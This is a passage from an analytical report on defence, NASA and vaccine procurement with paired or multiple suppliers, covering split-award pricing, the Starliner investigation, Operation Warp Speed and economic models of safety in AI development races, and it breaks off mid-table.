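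Advocates of second sources reject the comparison with an ideal single supplier. Gansler and colleagues argue that firms learn this quickly only when a competitor forces them to, and that a monopolist's costs fall more slowly or even rise. This central disagreement is very hard to resolve because, as Harrison points out, measuring what competition saved requires knowing what the same weapon would have cost without it.

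Officials often didn't try to find out whether using two suppliers saved money. GAO's *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984) examined 27 items that the armed forces were buying from two suppliers in fiscal year 1981. For 26 of them, nobody could produce an analysis of costs and benefits. The one analysis GAO obtained predicted a likely loss of $600,000 to $4.6 million. However, the services mainly wanted spare factories in case of war and regarded price as secondary. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined four missile programmes and found that the government had lost money on all of them.

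The fighter engines probably did better, but some of the claimed savings are too large. The Air Force's programme office estimated net savings of $2 billion to $3 billion. Gansler and colleagues also reproduce yearly estimates for 1985 to 1989 that add up to $9.55 billion in savings on purchase costs alone. If the $130 million in Pratt's first offer was the price of its 40 engines, all the engines ordered in those five years cost only about $4.7 billion. The yearly estimates rise steadily from $1.40 billion to $2.18 billion, so they look like running totals that someone added together by mistake. If so, the purchase saving was about $2.2 billion, much closer to the programme office's figure. Rodriguez considers even a $3 billion saving difficult to confirm.

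The same argument arose again over the F-35, a single-engine fighter that the Pentagon planned to buy in much larger numbers. Pratt made its engine, and from 1996 Congress funded a rival from GE and Rolls-Royce. Three official analyses of the potential savings reached different results, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. GAO expected long-run savings of at least 10% to 13%, while the Pentagon's own cost analysts expected no net savings. The Institute for Defense Analyses calculated that competition would have to cut the combined cost of buying and running the engines by about 18% to recover the initial investment. According to Harrison, the institute estimated savings of 11% to 18% on purchases alone. Even at the top of that range, running costs would also have had to fall by about 18% to break even.

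The Pentagon eventually cancelled the second engine because of budget pressure. None of these savings figures includes the safety benefit of having a different engine in part of the fleet, which could be considerable for a single-engine aircraft. Because that benefit is hard to price, it is easy to leave out when money is short. A later effort to develop a new generation of fighter engines ended similarly in the fiscal year 2024 budget, before production began.

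### How two bidders can both charge more

Having two bidders doesn't guarantee a competitive price. In 1989 GAO's *Contract Pricing* described 30 contracts with paired suppliers, worth $8.8 billion, for which Pentagon officials had wrongly found adequate price competition. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cost-Effectiveness of Dual Sourcing Major Components of the Aegis Weapon System* (1991) found the same problem with parts of the Navy's main air-defence system.

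One reason is that the losing firm still gets an order. Harrison shows in a bidding model that some ways of dividing the work encourage firms to bid higher. Suppose the low bidder gets 60 units and the high bidder gets 40, each at its own price, and the most profit either can charge is $10 a unit. A firm that asks for the full $10 and loses still makes $400. Winning with a profit of $6 a unit would bring only $360, so neither firm has reason to accept a profit below $6.67 a unit. With a split of 75 to 25, that minimum falls to $3.33. A buyer that guarantees the loser a large share, perhaps to keep it healthy, gives up much of the pressure on firms to bid low.

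In a series of papers that includes *Coordination in Split Award Auctions* (1992), the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao found a subtler problem that arises when each firm can bid for part of the order as well as all of it. This arrangement is common. For example, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes yearly competitions in which firms bid to supply "some or all" of the units.

In a simple example, two identical firms can each build the whole order at a cost of 100, or half of it at a cost of 45. The buyer takes the cheapest offer or pair of offers. If it insists on a single winner, the firms undercut each other until the price falls to 100, and neither makes a profit.

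Now the buyer allows bids for half the order. Each firm asks 55 for half and 110 for the whole, so the buyer pays 110 whatever it chooses. If it splits the order, each firm receives 55, spends 45 and makes a profit of 10.

Neither firm can do better by changing its bid. A firm that offers the whole order for slightly less than 110 wins everything, but building it costs 100, so the firm earns slightly less than 10. A firm that lowers its price for half earns less on the half it would have won anyway. A firm that raises that price to 56 brings the cost of splitting to 111, and the buyer can buy the whole order from its rival for 110. The buyer never accepts the offers to build everything, but because it could, neither firm can charge more for half.

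The table shows why the price settles no higher than 55, assuming that each firm asks twice as much for the whole order as for half:

| Price for half | Profit from sharing the order | Profit from undercutting to take all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Slightly below 0 |
| 55 | 10 | Slightly below 10 |
| 60 | 15 | Slightly below 20 |

If P is the price for half the production, a firm earns P − 45 by sharing and almost 2P − 100 by undercutting. Sharing earns at least as much when P is 55 or less. Any price from 50 to 55 is stable, and both firms prefer 55.

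The buyer therefore pays 10 more than it would with a single winner, even though splitting the work reduces the cost of production from 100 to 90. The firms can coordinate tacitly, without speaking to each other or making the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids, but each has to expect the other to cooperate. If either firm asks far too much for half the order, a split becomes impossible, and the two are back to competing for the whole order at 100.

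The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that building the order in two halves costs less than building it whole. This can be true when factories are nearly full and extra output requires overtime or new machinery. If learning affects costs more than these capacity limits do, the result no longer holds. With Harrison's learning curve, half the order would cost about 59 instead of 45. A firm would then prefer the whole order at any price for half above 41, so sharing is never the better choice.

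Washington cites research by Greer and Liao on missiles that fits this pattern. They found that competition lost money when the suppliers were using more than 80% of their capacity. But a simpler explanation is that busy firms have less need to win work, so they don't cut their prices.

The firms in the example also know each other's costs. Washington reports that in Anton and Yao's work, the buyer does better with a single winner when costs are common knowledge, but a split can benefit both the buyer and the bidders when firms know different things about costs. The buyer in the example is also passive. It could refuse to pay more than 100, or announce in advance that it will choose a single winner, though choosing a single winner would mean losing its second source.

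Finally, the example has only two firms. They can coordinate because each can block the split, and a third bidder would take that power away. A third firm with the same costs could offer half the order for 54 and push out one of the others, and the firms would keep undercutting each other until the price of each half fell to 45. The buyer would then pay 90, less than in a contest for the whole order.

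On this reasoning, the leading AI developers are unlikely to coordinate on price in this way. Once a developer has built a model, supplying it to a second government office costs much less than building it, so splitting an order between two developers probably costs more than giving it all to one. A shortage of computing capacity could reverse that, since each firm might then find half of a large order easy to serve and all of it very expensive. There are also more than two developers, but this helps prevent coordination only on work that at least three of them are able and willing to do. For classified systems, there may be fewer such developers than the list of contracts suggests.

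## NASA's crew capsules: the cost of keeping a second supplier

The Air Force could punish either engine maker by shrinking its share of the next order, because both made engines that worked. NASA has been trying since 2014 to establish two suppliers of crewed spacecraft, but only one has finished its capsule. In June 2024, NASA launched two astronauts in the other company's capsule, which temporarily lost control as it approached the International Space Station. Investigators concluded that NASA had accepted more risk partly because it wanted two suppliers.

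### Fixed prices and shared responsibility for safety

After the space shuttle retired in 2011, astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that Soyuz seats on flights from 2006 to 2020 cost NASA between $21.3 million and $86 million each. NASA agreed to the highest price in 2018, when it still had no other way to send astronauts to the station.

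In 2014, NASA awarded Commercial Crew contracts to two of the eight American companies it had given early development money. Boeing's contract for its Starliner capsule was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's for Crew Dragon $2.6 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which summarises a second audit from June 2026. Each company was to fly six missions to the International Space Station. The auditors estimated in 2019 that a seat would cost about $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX.

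The prices were fixed, so each company had to pay for its own cost overruns. NASA paid in instalments as a company reached milestones such as readiness reviews and launches, and it could pay up to 75% of a mission's price before launch. It could not start paying for later missions until the company had passed a major design review, although in 2018 it waived that rule for Boeing's third mission.

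In 2011 NASA published its safety requirements for the capsules, which drew on those for its own earlier spacecraft. The companies designed the capsules and produced evidence that they met the requirements, and NASA checked the evidence. NASA would certify a capsule for regular flights only after a crewed test. On paper, this set a demanding minimum standard for safety. But the companies owned the capsules and sold NASA a service, so NASA's engineers saw less of the design than they would have with a government spacecraft.

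Both companies had serious failures in testing. Boeing had a fuel leak and a fire during an engine test in 2018, and SpaceX's parachutes failed in a drop test in 2019. NASA OIG warned in 2019 that NASA was postponing some tests from uncrewed to crewed flights to protect the schedule, which could endanger astronauts. SpaceX earned its certification in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions by the time of the 2026 audit, while Boeing is still not certified.

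### The extra $287 million

In 2016, when NASA was ordering each company's third to sixth missions, Boeing asked for more than its contract's fixed prices, and NASA's procurement office objected. After long negotiations, NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above those prices, or about $71.8 million a mission. In return, Boeing promised to prepare missions faster and to let NASA move launch dates more freely.

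NASA justified the payment by predicting an 18-month gap in flights between Boeing's second and third missions. NASA OIG found the prediction badly flawed. NASA had counted from the second mission's launch, but that crew would stay on the station for about six months, so the gap was really 13 months. Boeing planned to launch its first two missions a month apart, and delaying the second by five months would have cut the gap to eight months. Delaying the first until May 2019, when the last crew with a Soyuz seat was due home, would have cut it to three months. NASA officials also knew that Boeing was about to offer them more Soyuz seats, which it had obtained in a legal settlement. Boeing formally offered five seats for $373.5 million five days after NASA agreed to the higher mission prices.

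The prediction also assumed that neither SpaceX nor Russia would be able to fly. This had some basis, because a SpaceX rocket had exploded on the launch pad in September 2016 and a Russian cargo launch failed that December. But NASA never asked SpaceX to propose a way of filling the gap, even though SpaceX needed only 24 months to prepare a mission, compared with Boeing's 32.

Several officials told the auditors that a major reason for paying was to keep Boeing as a second supplier. Senior managers believed that Boeing could not afford to continue at the contract prices. They may have been right, since Boeing has now lost more than $2 billion on the contract, according to New Space Economy. The auditors acknowledged the benefit of hindsight but still questioned $187 million of the payment as unnecessary. Ten years later, Boeing has not flown any of the four missions.

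NASA paid Boeing to close a gap that Boeing had helped create by passing the design review 13 months late. Under a fixed price, the supplier is supposed to bear the cost of its own delays.

### A known fault on a crewed flight

Starliner steers with small rocket engines called thrusters. Tests before its first flight showed that the thrusters could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to handle.

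NASASpaceflight (2026) recounts what followed. On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much. Ten of them failed, and the capsule did not reach the station. In 2021 engineers called off a launch because 13 of the 24 valves supplying oxidiser to the thrusters had stuck shut. Starliner reached the station in May 2022, but three more thrusters failed on the way. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, has said that the inquiries into these flights often stopped at a fault's immediate cause or accepted the fault as unexplained.

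NASA agreed to fly a crew anyway. It accepted the thruster risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the investigators' report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. Shortly before launch, engineers also discovered that Starliner lacked some of the required backup for the engine firing that brings it out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in the design.

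Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters cut out and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. The investigators supported the decision to dock, because backing away could have made the thruster problems worse. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the capsule's software had disabled the thrusters, which were not broken, because their pressure had fallen outside the permitted range. Heat had caused this by turning some of the oxidiser to vapour and making seals in the valves swell.

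After months of tests, NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. It landed safely, but another thruster failed during the descent. If the one remaining backup had failed too, any crew on board would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule on 18 March 2025, after 286 days in space on a trip NASA had planned to last about ten days (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026).

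### What the investigators found

NASA appointed an independent team to investigate in February 2025 and released its 311-page report a year later, with 61 recommendations. The team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers, and identified three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it.
- Boeing did too little systems engineering and did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which it had qualified them.
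- The culture of NASA's Commercial Crew Program "prioritized provider success over technical rigor", in the report's words, which SpaceQ (2026) reproduces.

When NASA released the report, Isaacman said the agency had let its goal of having two providers "influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission".

Most of the evidence for this comes from the interviews. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. While the astronauts were on the station, some staff thought programme officials and Boeing were lobbying for Starliner when they presented data, and one compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe.

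NASA's conduct after the flight fits the same pattern. The mission had cost about a hundred times the threshold for NASA's most serious class of mishap, but NASA took 21 months to declare one, and at first the programme investigated itself. In his letter to staff, Isaacman partly blamed concern for the programme's reputation. NASA OIG gives a less damning explanation for the delay, that NASA's rules on reporting mishaps were ambiguous.

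This is good evidence that officials felt pressure to protect Starliner, but weaker evidence that the pressure came from wanting two suppliers. Managers usually want their own programme to succeed, however many suppliers it has. Investigators also cited schedule pressure in the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, when NASA had no second American crew vehicle to protect. Starliner had been within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, and that alone could have worn people down.

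On the other hand, NASA did not urgently need Starliner in 2024. SpaceX had been carrying its astronauts for nearly four years, so NASA could have waited for Boeing to fix the thrusters without losing access to the station. Wanting a second supplier was one of its few reasons to hurry.

Isaacman emphasised the period during and after the mission. The decision that put the crew in danger came before launch, and there is less evidence of pressure at that stage. Witnesses described the most pressure while the crew was in orbit, but NASA eventually made the cautious choice then.

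### Why NASA could not threaten to drop Boeing

A buyer that badly wants a second supplier has trouble disciplining that supplier. Suppose a second capsule is worth $1 billion to NASA, and a fault in it carries an expected loss of $300 million. Boeing could fix the fault for $100 million. NASA can threaten to drop Boeing if it refuses, but dropping Boeing would cost NASA $1 billion and save only $300 million, so Boeing has little reason to believe the threat.

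NASA must then either pay for the repair or fly with the fault. Paying is the better choice, because $100 million spent on the repair avoids a $300 million loss. But if the repair also delays the flight, and NASA puts the cost of the delay at more than $200 million, flying with the fault is better. A weak threat can therefore lead the buyer to pay more or to tolerate more risk, and NASA did both.

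If instead a third company had a capsule nearly ready, and losing Boeing would cost NASA only $50 million, NASA would rather drop Boeing than pay for the repair. Boeing would then have to pay for the repair itself to keep the contract.

The threat of losing future business can make a supplier careful even if the loss isn't certain. In the earlier example from Calzolari and Spagnolo's model, future business was worth $45 million to the supplier and careful work cost it $20 million, so it would take care if it saw at least a 44% chance of losing that business otherwise. Boeing had good reason to think its own chance of losing NASA's business was lower, since NASA had already paid extra to keep it as a supplier.

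NASA did have a milder threat. It could keep Boeing under contract but refuse to put astronauts in its capsule, because SpaceX was flying them. Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the causes of the failures and the propulsion system is fully qualified. The drawback is that a company losing money on every month of delay has a strong reason to argue that its capsule is ready.

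NASA could also buy fewer flights. In November 2025 it cut Boeing's firm order from six crewed missions to one cargo flight and three crewed missions, with two more as options. Emily B reports that NASA restored the last two missions in September 2026, before Starliner had flown again, but has not yet authorised Boeing to start work on them. The 2026 audit questioned a further $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, some of it for flights that may never happen. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA accepted the auditors' recommendation to delay payments until Starliner is certified.

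### The case for two suppliers

The same policy also let NASA bring Wilmore and Williams home without another flight on Starliner. If NASA had signed only one contract in 2014, it might well have chosen Boeing. NASA OIG found that the agency was overconfident in the company because of its long experience in space. With only Boeing under contract, NASA would have depended on Russia for the following decade, and in 2024 it would have been under much more pressure to bring the crew back in a capsule it did not trust.

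This is a strong argument for funding two developers at the start, as Nelson's model recommends, but it does not show that NASA should have kept both until the end. The buyer in Nelson's model keeps only the better prototype, whereas NASA had a working capsule in 2020 and continued to support the failing one.

NASA defends that choice by pointing to future needs. The station is due to retire in 2030, but NASA expects to send astronauts to commercial stations after that, and SpaceX plans to phase out Crew Dragon. Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's operations in low Earth orbit, told reporters in September 2026 that certifying Starliner matters for both the current station and the commercial ones, Spaceflight Now reported. Despite his criticism, Isaacman also says the country benefits from having more than one way to reach orbit. Boeing says it remains committed to "two commercial crew providers".

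The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Starliner working soon. NASA plans an uncrewed test in December 2026 or January 2027 and a crewed flight in mid-2028. Emily B expects only three handovers between the two companies' capsules before the station retires, compared with the dozens NASA originally had in mind. If SpaceX then withdraws Crew Dragon as planned, NASA could again have a single supplier, Boeing, which has the worse safety record of the two.

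### How much would recur with AI developers

A government office that buys AI would probably also have too little insight into the product, because AI developers own their models and sell access to them, much as Boeing sells rides. NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulators but never used it, so it could not fully analyse the failures that occurred in simulation. The office could likewise fail to use a right to see a developer's safety tests, especially if nobody there has the time or skill to read them. NASA OIG found that NASA was also short of staff for this kind of oversight.

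Competitors may also learn little from each other's accidents. NASA blacked out many technical details in the public version of the Starliner report, partly to protect Boeing's proprietary information. An AI developer would presumably ask for the same protection after a serious failure, and the buyer would have to decide whether its other suppliers needed the details.

The government's threat to drop a supplier is less likely to be as weak as NASA's where several AI developers already sell models that can do the job. Dropping one of four still leaves three, and an excluded developer can return with a new model much sooner than a company could build a new spacecraft. For work that only two developers can do, such as some classified projects, the government could easily end up in NASA's position. It could also end up there if officials treat the number of suppliers as a measure of their own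 success.

AI developers also depend less on the government than Boeing's capsule business depends on NASA. They are less likely to need extra payments to stay in the market, so the government has less reason to overlook faults to keep them in business.

Refusing to use a product is a good safeguard only if the buyer can tell that something is wrong. Starliner's thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, and engineers could measure their temperature and pressure. NASA also had decades of experience in deciding whether a spacecraft was fit to carry people, yet it still launched Starliner with a crew. Officials who buy AI have less information to judge by, and developers replace their models every few months, so evidence that one version is safe may not apply to the next.

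## COVID-19 vaccines: several developers under one safety regulator

When the US government funded six COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, it largely separated funding from decisions about safety, whereas NASA both paid for Starliner and decided whether it was safe to fly. The Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services ran the vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, but a company could not supply the public until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised its vaccine.

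The programme aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to the review article *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*.

### Six vaccines and three technologies

Officials backed two vaccines from each of three technologies so that a problem with one technology would not stop the whole programme. All six vaccines train the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making the spike, the viral-vector vaccines deliver instructions inside a harmless virus, and the protein vaccines contain the spike itself. Only the protein technology had already been used in licensed vaccines, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

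Each company's first production order was for 100 million doses. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) sets out the terms:

| Company | Technology | First order ($ billion) | Paid before authorisation? | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 1.95 | No | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 1.2 | Yes | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
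| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | 1.0 | Yes | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 1.2 | Yes | First large-trial results announced |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | Yes | US large trial under way |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 1.8 | Yes | Mid-stage trial under way |

By then the programme had committed at least $20 billion. The Defense Department awarded the production contracts. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through other transaction agreements, and agencies chose them largely because this type of agreement was quick to sign. The department also stationed staff in factories, and Army engineers oversaw work to expand them.

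A company lost very little by coming second. Moderna received authorisation a week after Pfizer, and by April 2021 the US government had ordered 300 million doses from each. The companies therefore had less reason to rush than under a winner-take-all award.

### What the programme sped up

Vaccine makers usually run clinical trials in sequence. A phase 1 trial checks safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 includes up to a few hundred, and phase 3 can include many thousands. Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit financial risk, because each phase is expensive and its results show whether the next is worth paying for.

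Operation Warp Speed took over much of the companies' financial risk by paying them to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away, and nobody outside the trials would have received one. Manufacturing early saved months without making the vaccines less safe.

Overlapping studies and reviewing data faster probably exposed trial volunteers to somewhat more risk. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One company spent three weeks reviewing data that it might normally have studied for six months. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying in some cases on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology.

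Every company collected safety data from a small group before moving to a large trial, and none skipped phase 3. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that development generally followed traditional practice. This is fairly good evidence that the race did not lead to serious corner-cutting, although GAO relied partly on the companies' own answers and did not assess whether the vaccines met the legal standards for authorisation. GAO also had no single-developer programme for comparison, so it could not tell whether competition made the companies more or less careful.

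### Paying when the regulator says yes

Pfizer had the strictest payment terms. The government would pay $19.50 a dose, but only after the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. If safety or efficacy data led Pfizer to stop development, the government could end the agreement at no cost.

The other five companies received payments as they reached milestones, without needing authorisation first. But the FDA's decisions still affected their income. The government could end Moderna's contract if it failed to win authorisation, and AstraZeneca's if the FDA halted its trials for long enough. Moderna would earn an extra $3 a dose, or $300 million on the first order, if it won authorisation by 31 January 2021, which it did six weeks before the deadline.

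In Holmstrom and Milgrom's renovation example, a bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect everything else. Moderna's bonus for speed was much safer because the company could collect it only if it satisfied the FDA, whose requirements set a minimum standard for safety.

Payment on authorisation also gives a company a strong reason to press the regulator to authorise its vaccine quickly. Pfizer had the most to gain from doing so, since it would be paid nothing until the FDA authorised its vaccine. Such terms protect the public only if the regulator is able and willing to refuse authorisation.

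The government had less oversight of Pfizer than of the other five companies. Pfizer took no federal development money, and its agreement gave officials no right to station staff in its factories, which the other five allowed.

### What the FDA required

The FDA published its main requirements in June 2020, before the companies had trial results to argue over. The FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) reproduces them. A company had to compare its vaccine with a placebo in a large trial in which neither volunteers nor researchers knew who had received which. The vaccine had to reduce cases by an estimated 50% or more, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%.

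The phase 3 trials planned for about 150 cases each. If two equal groups produced 100 cases on placebo and 50 on the vaccine, the estimated efficacy would be 50%, and the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 30%. A vaccine therefore had to do roughly this well to pass. Pfizer's and Moderna's both reached about 95%, so neither company had much temptation to exaggerate its efficacy results. A vaccine with a true efficacy of 45% would have been a much harder test of the regulatory system.

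For emergency authorisation, the FDA also wanted at least half of the phase 3 volunteers to have been followed for two months after their final dose. It wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least a month, and generally at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse. Companies also had to show that each factory could make the vaccine consistently.

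The two-month rule was a compromise, since the FDA normally asks for six months of safety data before granting a full licence. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, by the FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020), argued that harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would be enough to detect and assess them. The World Health Organization had proposed three months. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the consumer representative at the FDA's advisory meeting asked, "Isn't two months a little short?"

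### Political pressure on the FDA

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which helped run the programme. The FDA was independent of the vaccine companies, but not of the administration, which wanted a vaccine quickly.

In September 2020 the FDA sent its emergency guidance to the White House for approval. The two-month rule made authorisation before the November presidential election very unlikely. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later told the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that White House officials had objected to the rule. After weeks of delay, the FDA published the requirements on 6 October in a briefing document for its advisers, without asking permission. It released the full guidance hours later (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

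Democrats led that subcommittee and were investigating a Republican administration, but Mezher's account supports its version of the main events. In 2024 a Republican-led subcommittee accused the Biden administration of pressing the FDA to cut corners on the full approval of Pfizer's vaccine, according to the conservative outlet Heartland Daily News (2024). Both reports are partisan, but they suggest that an administration of either party may pressure a regulator when it badly wants the product.

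The FDA was able to keep the two-month rule in 2020 partly because it could appeal to the public. Hahn said he had resisted changes because the press would report them and confidence in the vaccines would fall. A safety office working in secret, as it might on a classified AI contract, could not defend itself this way.

### One safety board for five trials

Large medical trials usually have a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), a group of outside experts who can see which volunteers received the real treatment while the trial is running. The board can recommend a pause if it sees signs of harm. Dilts, Harrell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Securely sharing DSMB reports to speed decision making* that each trial traditionally has its own board, which does not see data from other trials.

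Operation Warp Speed used a single 11-member board for the phase 3 trials of five of its six vaccines. Pfizer ran its trial separately. Government scientists, companies and regulators also agreed on similar trial designs, statistical methods and definitions of mild and severe disease (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*). The agreement made it harder for a company to pick an easier test for its own vaccine.

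A common board can notice a pattern that separate boards would miss. Suppose two related vaccines each cause a serious reaction in 1 in 20,000 people, and each company vaccinates 20,000 volunteers. One case might be a coincidence, so a board worries only when it sees two. The chance of seeing at least two cases is about 26% for a board watching one trial and about 59% for a board watching both.

Competing companies may not want to tell each other about hazards. Here they gave their data to a common board, which could use what it learned from one trial to judge another without showing a company's results to its rivals. Mena Lora and colleagues report that the board guided changes to the trials, but they don't identify a hazard that separate boards would have missed. The case for a common board therefore depends more on this reasoning than on a measured benefit.

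### The nine-company pledge

On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine drug companies promised to seek authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. The trial would have to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA, according to the text published by Pfizer. Every company behind the six vaccines signed, as did Merck.

Michigan Public (2020) reported that the companies wanted to reassure the public and counter fears of political pressure before the election. *Covid-19*, Dyer's news report in the BMJ, also presented the pledge as a refusal to bow to political pressure. The companies had a commercial reason to act together as well. If one company rushed out a bad vaccine, people might refuse the others' vaccines too. But a company that waited alone could lose early sales to a less careful rival, and a joint promise reduced that worry.

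The companies coordinated openly against the wishes of the buyer's political leaders, and their coordination favoured safety. It was probably lawful. Antitrust law mainly bars rivals from fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting supply. An agreement to delay a product can restrict supply, but these companies promised to wait only for evidence that the FDA already expected. A private agreement to wait longer than the regulator required would be much harder to defend.

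The companies' pledge may not have changed what they did. It had no penalties and did not say how long they would follow trial volunteers, and the FDA could have rejected an early application anyway. Its greater effect may have been to make it politically harder for the White House to demand a weaker standard.

### Pauses and rare harms

In autumn 2020, AstraZeneca and Janssen each paused their vaccine trials after a volunteer fell ill, and resumed them after safety reviews. The pauses show that the companies and their monitors were willing to accept delays while competing with other developers.

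Even large trials can miss rare harms. US health authorities found 11.1 cases of severe allergic reaction per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gives 20,000 people one dose each has about an 80% chance of having no cases. In April 2021, after six reports of a rare, severe type of blood clot, health officials recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine. Doctors in Europe had found similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses the same technology.

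Officials were able to pause the Janssen vaccine because they had alternatives. Janssen was due to supply only 87 million of the 487 million doses that GAO listed for delivery by the end of May, and the rest were mRNA vaccines. The mRNA vaccines turned out to have a different rare harm, heart inflammation that mainly affected young men. Choosing several technologies had made the vaccines less likely to fail together.

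The suppliers were less independent of one another in manufacturing. Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredient for both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines, and in early 2021 its Baltimore plant contaminated a batch of one with material from the other. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that Emergent ruined tens of millions of doses in all. Two AI developers that rent computing from the same company could likewise share a hidden weakness.

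The FDA eventually authorised four of the six vaccines, the last being Novavax's in July 2022. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's never reached the US public.

The companies faced little risk of lawsuits over these harms because the government had used a 2005 law on public health emergencies to protect them from nearly all injury claims except those for wilful misconduct. Injured people had to apply to a federal compensation fund instead. This removed one usual reason to be careful, so safety depended even more on the FDA and the companies' concern for their reputations. Giving AI developers the same protection without an equally strong regulator would be much riskier.

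### Why AI is harder to regulate this way

The FDA already had the legal power to keep an unsafe vaccine off the market and decades of experience using that power. A company could not avoid the FDA's tests by turning down a government contract, whereas an AI developer that dislikes a buyer's safety requirements can usually still sell its model to everyone else.

Vaccine trials also had an agreed measure of success, the number of people who became ill with and without the vaccine. There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI system is from accidents. Krause and Gruber could defend two months of follow-up because doctors knew from many earlier vaccines when reactions usually begin. Nobody has a comparable record of how long an AI system must run before its serious failures appear.

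People received the vaccine that the companies had tested, and manufacturers had to show that any change in production left it essentially the same. A buyer that paid for an AI system once it was authorised would have to decide which model updates, and which new tools or data that customers connect, require a new test.

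## Economic models of subsidised competition between AI developers

AI developers mostly compete without a regulator like the FDA. Vaccine companies gained nothing by skipping a safety trial, because the FDA would then have refused to authorise their vaccines. Economists have modelled how competition without such a regulator affects safety. The work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models rival teams that can reach a powerful AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when a government or another backer makes computing power cheaper for some or all of the competitors.

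### The choice between performance and safety

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is

p = B × Xp^β

where Xp is the computing power it spends on performance, B is how productive it is, and β is how quickly performance grows with computing power. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing power to double its performance. Its safety is

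s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where Xs is the computing power it spends on safety, and A and α do the same jobs as B and β. The last term allows for safety becoming harder as systems become more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

The number s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so the probability that it causes none is s/(1 + s). If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. In the basic version, the developers' risks are independent, as in the earlier accident calculation, so the probability that no disaster happens is the product of each developer's probability of causing none.

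A developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If anybody does, every developer pays a cost d. Writing σ for the chance of no disaster, q for the developer's chance of winning and r for the price of computing power, its expected payoff is

(σ × q) − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

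An example shows why developers cut corners. Two developers each have an 80% chance of causing no disaster and a 50% chance of winning. The chance that neither causes a disaster is 64%, so each expects 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 of the prize. If one moves some computing power from safety to performance, its chance of winning rises to 55% and its chance of causing no disaster falls to 78%, so its expected prize rises to 0.8 × 0.78 × 0.55 = 0.343.

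If the other developer does the same, both are back to a 50% chance of winning, and each expects 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.304. Both have lost money and a disaster is more likely. In this example, the cost d deters the first move only if it is more than about 1.45 times the prize.

### Bigger budgets for everyone

Now suppose α and β are both 0.5, s is 4 for both developers, and each gets four times as much computing power but divides it in the same proportions as before. Performance doubles for both, so neither is more likely to win. Safety changes by a factor of 4^(α − θβ), which can go either way:

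| θ | New value of s | Chance that one developer causes no disaster | Chance that neither does |
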